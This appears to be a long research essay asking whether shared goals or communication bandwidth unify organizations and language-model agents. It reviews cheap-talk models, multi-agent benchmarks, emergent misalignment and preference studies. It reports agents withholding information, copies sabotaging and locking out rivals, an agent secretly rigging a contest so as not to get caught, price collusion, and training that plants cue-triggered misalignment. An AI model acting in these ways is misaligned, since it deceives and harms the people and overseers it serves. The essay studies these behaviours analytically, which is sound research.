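Suppose a plant needs between $0 and $100,000 for heating next winter, with every amount equally likely, and only the plant manager knows the figure. Head office wants to grant exactly what the plant needs. The manager wants $5,000 more, a bias of 1/20 of the range. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they prefer.

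If head office believed every figure it received, the manager would always add $5,000. Head office would learn to subtract $5,000, the manager would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the manager can still send believable messages if they are vague enough:

| Manager's message | What the plant needs | What head office grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 to $13,300 | $6,700 |
| Medium | $13,300 to $46,700 | $30,000 |
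| High | $46,700 to $100,000 | $73,300 |

A manager who needs $13,300 would most like to get $18,300. Since $6,700 and $30,000 are equally far from that amount, he gains nothing by exaggerating. A manager who needs less would lose by exaggerating. The same reasoning applies to a manager who needs $46,700.

If β is the bias as a share of the range, the number of distinguishable messages can't exceed the largest whole number N for which

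2N(N − 1)β < 1

With β = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. Three messages carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A daily meeting or a channel as wide as a residual stream wouldn't add a fourth, because distrust sets the limit. A smaller conflict of interest would allow more messages, up to 22 if the manager wanted only $100 too much. With a bias of $25,000 or more, he couldn't convey anything.

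The limit applies to a single exchange that head office can't check. A real head office could read the plant's gas meter, or stop listening to a manager who had exaggerated before.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses the same kind of communication in a model of a company with two divisions. Each division's manager knows its local conditions and cares mainly about its profit. In one version, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. In the other, they talk to each other and decide for themselves.

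The managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, since headquarters cares about the profits of both divisions and the other manager doesn't. But as coordination becomes more important, this difference shrinks and eventually disappears. Headquarters pays less attention to local conditions because it wants a compromise, so the managers exaggerate more and their reports become less informative. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other, because a mismatch between their decisions would hurt them both. Alonso and colleagues mention the committee that General Motors set up in 1923, where engineers from its largely independent divisions exchanged ideas.

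In this model, the managers communicate better even though each still favors the same division as before. The model has no physical limits on communication, so the quality of a channel depends entirely on the interests of the people using it. If companies with good internal communication do tend to have common goals, the goals may be the cause of the good communication, which is the reverse of what the bandwidth objection assumes.

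### Whether a network's parts have private interests

An attention head would behave like the plant manager only if it had an interest that differed from the rest of the network's and its output changed to serve that interest. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce this, because it adjusts all the components to reduce the same error, and a signal that misled later components would usually increase that error. The evidence the head used may also still be in the stream for later components to read, as if head office could read the gas meter itself. In these respects, a network's parts are more like Dessein and Santos's workers than like division managers.

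Shard theory gives some reason for doubt. A shard that steers the model toward situations in which it is active could receive more reinforcement than one that doesn't. A shard that favors finishing quickly might grow in this way at the expense of one that favors checking the work. This would be a kind of private interest, even if the network didn't represent it as one. But to mislead another shard for its own benefit, a shard would also need some model of how the other would react, and there is little reason to expect a few attention heads and neurons to have one.

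But shards can conflict without misleading each other, and then there would be no distrust for better communication to overcome. Companies can also be divided without deception, for example by incentive schemes that reward departments for different things, or by votes that give inconsistent results even though every voter is honest.

### How many bits a goal takes

A goal can be very short, so narrow channels may not be what keeps people from sharing one. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups of AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps. They instructed each agent, in fourteen words, to maximize the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. At the four bits per word that Bergey and DeDeo measured in conversation, fourteen words carry fewer than 60 bits and take less than five seconds to say. An instruction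 without any context would be less predictable and so carry more bits, but even five times as many would take less than half a minute at the same bit rate.

On this view, bandwidth has little to do with whether the parts share goals. Williamson's chief executive could email the fourteen words to all 100,000 workers without losing a word. If the workers then pursued other goals, the cause would have to be something other than the channel.

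The opposite view is that stating a goal is easier than working out what it requires. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the request "buy me new shoes", which doesn't specify size, budget or delivery date. A sensible buyer has to work out that all of them matter. Similarly, an operator who knows that she should maximize the company's profit still can't tell whether to stop the line when the glue won't set. That depends on the price of heating, the cost of returned products, the stock at other plants and the terms of contracts she has never seen.

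Organizations deal with this by giving people targets they can apply with the information they have, such as a number of units per hour. On most days the target serves the company's profit, but on a cold morning it rewards the operator for producing defective goods. Narrow channels can thus divide goals indirectly, by making substitute targets necessary. An operator who could consult everything the company knew wouldn't need one. This is probably the best reason to expect wider channels to unify goals somewhat, and it fits Grace's suggestion that choices suit a goal better when every part of a process takes the goal into account.

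It is less clear that the reason carries over to neural networks. Training adjusts a head that copies names so that its output tends to reduce the error on past texts. The head doesn't receive a goal and then apply it to the current sentence. Because the goal has mostly been applied before the forward pass begins, the channels between layers mostly have to carry facts about the sentence rather than the goal. Such a component can also resemble an operator with a substitute target, since what reduced the error in training may not do so in a new situation.

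### Copies that communicate in text

Copies of one language model have nearly identical dispositions, but they communicate mostly in text, which is a narrow channel. Because they share all their weights, each copy should interpret a short instruction in much the same way.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much such copies lose by having to communicate. They used 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model could usually solve, and split the information in each puzzle between two copies:

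collaboration tax = score of one copy with all the information − score of two copies with half each

The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their score when they worked in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost some. Losses were largest on spatial puzzles, where the two copies of a model could describe the same position in different ways.

The size of the channel can't explain much of this loss, because the copies could exchange up to 50 messages and often sent each other everything they had. In failed conversations, they stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without working through it again. When Sun and colleagues added instructions against these four mistakes, the copies recovered about 38% of the loss. Although the two copies had the same weights and the same goal, their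 effective bandwidth was low because they made poor use of the words they exchanged.

Results on programming are similar. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. They could send messages but couldn't see each other's work. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent adding both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

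Preventing the agents from sending messages made no significant difference to their success. Messages did reduce conflicting edits, because the agents told each other which lines they would change. But in one case, two agents that had divided the lines correctly still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't.

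Other tests support the same conclusion. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 often failed to coordinate even in simple environments. According to the survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a 2025 study of seven multi-agent systems attributed about 42% of failures to poor specifications, such as unclear roles, and 37% to misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions.

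Newer models are better at pooling information that is split between agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that supported the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

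Teams of copies also developed something like departments. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game. Agents using two older models kept changing the same files, and most of their changes conflicted and never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by having each agent work on its own files. A more recent model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still combined its changes successfully. Narrow channels can apparently lead copies to work semi-autonomously even when they have the same weights and assignment, so dividing up work is poor evidence that they have different goals.

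Identical dispositions also caused problems. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents each created a separate line of work with the same name. In another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. People would probably have tried more varied approaches, leaving some of the capacity usable.

### When a stated goal isn't enough

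Yadav and colleagues designed their test to make cooperation as easy as possible. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. A public directory showed which copy held each piece. Copies could send pieces without penalty and still keep them. An ideal group would have completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of this, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time:

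| Model | No automation | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Both OpenAI models did well when the software supplied every piece of information they asked for, and badly when they had to supply information to others. Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models were withholding information. The agents' private notes contained explicit strategic reasons for withholding it, though such notes can be rationalizations.

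The figures for o3-mini suggest that withholding isn't the whole explanation. Without automation, its agents answered 95% of the requests they received, yet the group did much worse once software sent the requests. The larger number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents. It is harder to explain by their being overwhelmed why a small bonus for each piece of information shared improved the results of models that had withheld information. An agent fully committed to the group's revenue would already have had enough reason to share.

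In this test, every agent received the full goal, and communication was free. The remaining losses must come from how the models interpreted the goal, how strongly they acted on it, or how well they worked out what it required. More bandwidth wouldn't obviously improve any of these.

### Copies with different instructions

Anthropic also tested copies whose goals conflicted. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, without knowing at first that the others existed. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own software as someone else's.

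The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. The test was the same for every model, so the difference came from the models' dispositions and abilities. Better communication channels might have let the agents discover the misunderstanding sooner, but several agents that knew about the conflict still chose force.

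Some of the negotiations resembled Crawford and Sobel's model. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to get caught. The others accepted the result and gave up their assignments. To an outside observer, the three agents would then have appeared to share a goal, although one of them had tried to bias the contest that decided it.

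Agents can also cooperate while keeping separate goals. In a pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximize their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A price takes only a few bits to convey, so a very narrow channel was enough for collusion. If shards reached a similar arrangement, a network could behave as though it had a single goal for as long as the arrangement suited all of them.

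### Records that every agent can check

Some large teams of copies work well. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 Anthropic agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999.

In an earlier project to prove the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Anthropic solved this by moving them to a platform that linked every statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could look up what still needed a proof. The later team of 1,000 agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They needed a third as many output tokens as the earlier team. This comparison somewhat overstates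 the advantage of the newer arrangement, because the later team started with 47 proved results from the earlier project.

A shared database has one of the residual stream's advantages, since any agent can read an entry directly without relying on a chain of summaries. Lean also removes much of the need for trust, because it checks the proofs. An agent can use another's result without having to believe a message about it, much as head office can read the gas meter itself instead of trusting a report.

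*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) found that checking makes a large difference. Park, Kontonis and colleagues tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. These games are easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, but Sonnet 4.6 rarely completes one alone. Five copies that shared a log of their findings completed 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate copies. It took 33 separate copies to match the team. The team also completed one game 65% of the time that no copy had completed in 64 attempts alone.

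In these games, an agent could tell whether a suggestion worked because the agent either reached the next level or didn't. On a set of computer tasks without such clear feedback, two communicating copies did no better than two separate ones. Separate copies also did better when the agents had little computing time, since communicating used some of it. The difference in feedback helps explain the contrast with *CooperBench*. Both sets of agents communicated in text, but those in the games could test what they were told, whereas the programming agents had to rely on claims about work they couldn't see.

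### Exchanging internal states

Text carries much less information than the channels inside a model, so copies of a model might do better if they exchanged internal states, such as the keys and values that attention heads read. Their identical weights would give them a common code, which two people's brains don't have.

The tests with a single agent give a rough idea of how much this could achieve, since two copies that could share everything would come close to being one agent with all the information. Sun and colleagues' puzzles and Anthropic's hiring decisions both suggest that most of the loss would disappear. Internal states might still be hard to use if each copy computed them without seeing the other's half of the problem, because a later position can read stored values but can't revise them.

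Exchanging internal states could even affect the agents' goals in the contest over programming languages. Those agents had the same weights and differed only in their instructions, which were part of the text they had read. If they shared all their internal states, each would have access to all three instructions. They might then recognize the conflict between the instructions and respond to it in the same way. But each agent would still know which instruction was its own and could keep favoring it.

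Unlike these agents, shards would differ from one another mainly in their weights, which determine how a component responds to the residual stream. The stream doesn't carry weights between components, so a shard could read everything another had written and still favor a different token just as strongly. Only further training would change that.

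## How far values are shared across a trained model's behaviour

Training a model further on one subject can change its answers on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws but didn't warn about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

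*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports no similar change when the answers contained secure code, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. If a model's coding ability belonged to something like a department with its own values, retraining that department should not have changed the medical advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also produced it by training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

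To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly affected misalignment, and named one of them the toxic persona. Adding that feature's direction to the internal state of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from that of the retrained models suppressed such answers.

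Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The features therefore probably formed while the models first learned from ordinary text, and later training only strengthened them.

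### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared average internal states and reported that much of the change lies along one direction in the residual stream. In their tests, this direction was very similar across models trained on different harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosine similarities in that study were above 0.8, far higher than for random directions.

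Such models may share components too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a model with three billion parameters on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one, on its own, moved the original model's state in the harmful direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Giving a copy's top five heads their original outputs made it less misaligned:

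| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice. That similarity turns out to matter. Li and colleagues compared the directions of models whose training data also differed in format. One dataset consisted of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and they rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content:

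| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. The increase is hard to explain because the two directions were almost perpendicular, but a single universal direction would certainly not produce it.

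Harmful behaviour also spreads unevenly. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the retrained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal states. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could also use the original model's states to predict which questions would get worse answers (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

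Some results in this field depend heavily on how misalignment is measured. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that misalignment scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used. The basic effect has appeared in many models and datasets, so these problems cast more doubt on its size than on its existence.

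Even if a direction changed behavior on every subject, that would show only that the subjects share a channel. If a company turned down the boiler that heats all its buildings, work would suffer in every department, whether or not the departments shared a goal. The misaligned answers don't suggest a common goal either. Recommending a bank robbery to one user and praising Nazis to another serves no obvious single end, and these answers fit a model that has adopted a villain's manner at least as well as one pursuing a goal.

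### Values that depend on a cue

Training can also confine harmful behavior to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. On ordinary test questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. But when they changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. Neither prompt asked for a recipe, so the harmful behavior had spread to other subjects but still depended on a reference to fishing or the sea.

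The pattern was the same when the training data mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with that mix and 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier reported that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples, and their models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code, although they behaved well on the standard questions. The educational version of the insecure code had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it also became misaligned when prompts contained cues from that training.

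A model's misaligned behaviour can depend on a feature of the prompt even when its training data contains no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), every training example was harmful, and every prompt asked the model to answer between start and end tags. The trained models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when a test question included that request, and at most 1% of the time when it didn't.

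A value that depends on a cue is much like a shard. The residual stream was just as wide with the cue as without it, so a wide channel evidently doesn't stop one set of weights from producing different values in different contexts. However, researchers built these cues into the training data on purpose, and it is uncertain how often ordinary training creates similar divisions.

### Preferences that fit one scale

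Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for shared values by testing whether a model's choices fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how unsettled the model's judgment of it is. The probability of choosing x over y is

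P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also picked their highest-utility option more often when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. The best did so more than 60% of the time.

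One objection is that Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent, even though its choice reverses with the order. Another is that a model could give consistent answers because it has learned which outcomes people usually prefer, much as a well-read person can predict an opinion poll without sharing the majority's views. The utilities of larger models also resembled one another more, which the researchers suspect is due to overlapping training data.

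The models' choices also didn't always match what they said about themselves. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference when asked directly.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that inconsistent choices come from several rankings inside one model. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If its choices reflect one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every item, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle.

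All seven models the researchers tested broke the rule more than noise of this kind could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. But this doesn't rule out the formula in *Utility Engineering*, where the variance can differ between outcomes. If the example above also included an outcome z, with an average utility of −1 and a variance of 15.5 to represent the model's high uncertainty about it, the formula would give 84% for x over y and 60% for y over z, but only 69% for x over z. These percentages break the stricter rule even though they come from a single ranking.

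Actual cycles are better evidence, because no choice of variances in the formula can produce them. When deciding whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each choice comes from one of up to five rankings. It usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and on a factual task, comparing the half-lives of isotopes. In another factual task, DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked which of two American cities was larger. Two of its rankings put Denver third out of 50 cities, while its main ranking put Denver forty-first. Values have no apparent bearing on Denver's size, so several rankings can come from confusion as well as from conflicting values.

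The number of rankings also varied by subject. A single ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its judgments of jokes required about three. Its dilemma choices still broke the stricter rule, so something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused those violations. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons in the same way could look like a second ranking, and they haven't confirmed the rankings by looking inside the models.

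Models' judgments about other people's preferences have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $10 to them. The models' estimates were too inconsistent for one utility function to describe. This finding concerns how well a model can represent someone else's values, not what its own values are.

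### Preferences that don't affect the work

If a value is shared across a model's behaviour, it should affect more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first ranked each model's preferences over outcomes such as policies or saving lives in particular countries, and these rankings predicted 94% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that in one, the sponsor promised to fund an outcome the model ranked high if its entry won, and in the other, an outcome it ranked low.

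Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the two entries:

| What differed between the prompts | Entry expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | Urged | 77% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61% |
| No stated outcome or a harmful one | No stated outcome | about 60% |

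The first result is no better than chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The harmful outcomes, which the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid, also show that a description of what the sponsor will fund can affect the writing.

The preferences may exist only when the models are making a choice. Or the models may value the outcomes without treating them as a reason to work better or worse. A translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well whichever one receives the fee. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether these preferences act as general goals, but doesn't show that they are meaningless.

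### Inconsistent errors with only one objective

Hägele and colleagues found a link between longer reasoning and incoherent errors. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the link. They therefore also compared attempts at the same question by models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. The attempts with longer reasoning were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

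In another experiment, they trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their average result got closer to the target and their attempts varied less, but the variation shrank more slowly, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. The transformers had learned from a single objective, so conflicting goals can't have caused their inconsistency.

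Averaging a model's answers doesn't reveal why they are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging 32 answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/32 of its original value. Averaging would have the same effect for a model that acted on one goal in half its attempts and on a different goal in the other half.

### What a model can report about itself

If information inside a model were available to all its behaviour, the model should be able to describe its own calculations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts what Anthropic found when it examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated that the sum was near 92. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model left this out and described steps it hadn't used. But when asked to round down 5 × √0.64, it described its steps correctly.

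The mismatch between the model's explanation and its calculation probably comes from training rather than a blocked channel. Models learn to explain addition from texts in which people explain how they add, and no person would mention first estimating that the sum is near 92. Training therefore does little to make the parts that produce the explanation use information from the parts that did the sum, even if the residual stream makes this possible.

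Li, Xiong and colleagues tested more systematically what models can report. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. The label depended on where the model's own internal state lay along a chosen direction. The model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

The models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. They did worse with directions that had no clear meaning, particularly those along which the models' states varied little. Even for the directions they could report, they did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to their internal states. The models could also shift their states along some directions on request, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the models wrote it themselves. The directions they could report or control made up only a small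 part of the stream.

The main objection is that a model could read the sentence and guess that immoral sentences get a 1, without monitoring its internal state. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) partly answers this with an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal state but kept the text the same, and the model's reports changed accordingly. Such abilities are still patchy. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal states, but DeepSeek-R1 cannot tell how long its own reasoning was.

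Models can report information about morality more easily than many other kinds of information. This is a form of integration, but a model could label every immoral sentence correctly and still take immoral actions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A model may behave inconsistently because it failed to use information it had, as in two-hop failures, because it has conflicting goals, or because its choices are noisy. None of these studies separates all three causes, but a suitable experiment could.

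Suppose a model decides whether to publish new versions of a program, and a log shows that one safety test failed. Some requests arrive as ordinary text and others as a Python template. The format has no bearing on whether publishing is wise, so a model that applied one goal well would decide the same way in both. The researchers would take three measurements:

1. They repeat each request many times and compare how often the model publishes in each format.
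2. They state the failed test right next to the decision and repeat the comparison.
3. They present other choices between speed and care in both formats, such as whether to skip a backup or a final check of a contract.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Publishing rate in the two formats | After stating the failed test | Other choices between speed and care |
|---|---|---|---|
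| Noise | Similar | Still similar | Similar in both formats |
| Poor integration | Different | Similar | No general shift toward speed |
| Conflicting goals | Different | Still different | More speed in one format |

The researchers would first have to check that the measurements work. They could train one model on examples with random errors, one that can't use the log when it reads a template, and one that learns to favor speed in templates and care in ordinary text. If they couldn't identify these known causes from the results, the same measurements would tell them little about a model whose cause is unknown.

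Conflicting goals could also be active at the same time in both formats. One shard might raise the score for publishing while another raises the score for waiting, leaving the model with a 60% chance of publishing. If the model answers with a single token and no reasoning, every repetition of the prompt runs the same forward pass, and only the random choice of token differs. Repeating the prompt therefore can't distinguish this conflict from ordinary uncertainty.

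To detect two goals in a model, the researchers would have to look at what each component adds to the scores. If the same components favored speed in decisions about software, backups and contracts, and another group consistently favored care, that would be good evidence of two goals. Switching off the first group should then make the model more careful in all these decisions without making it worse at reading the log.
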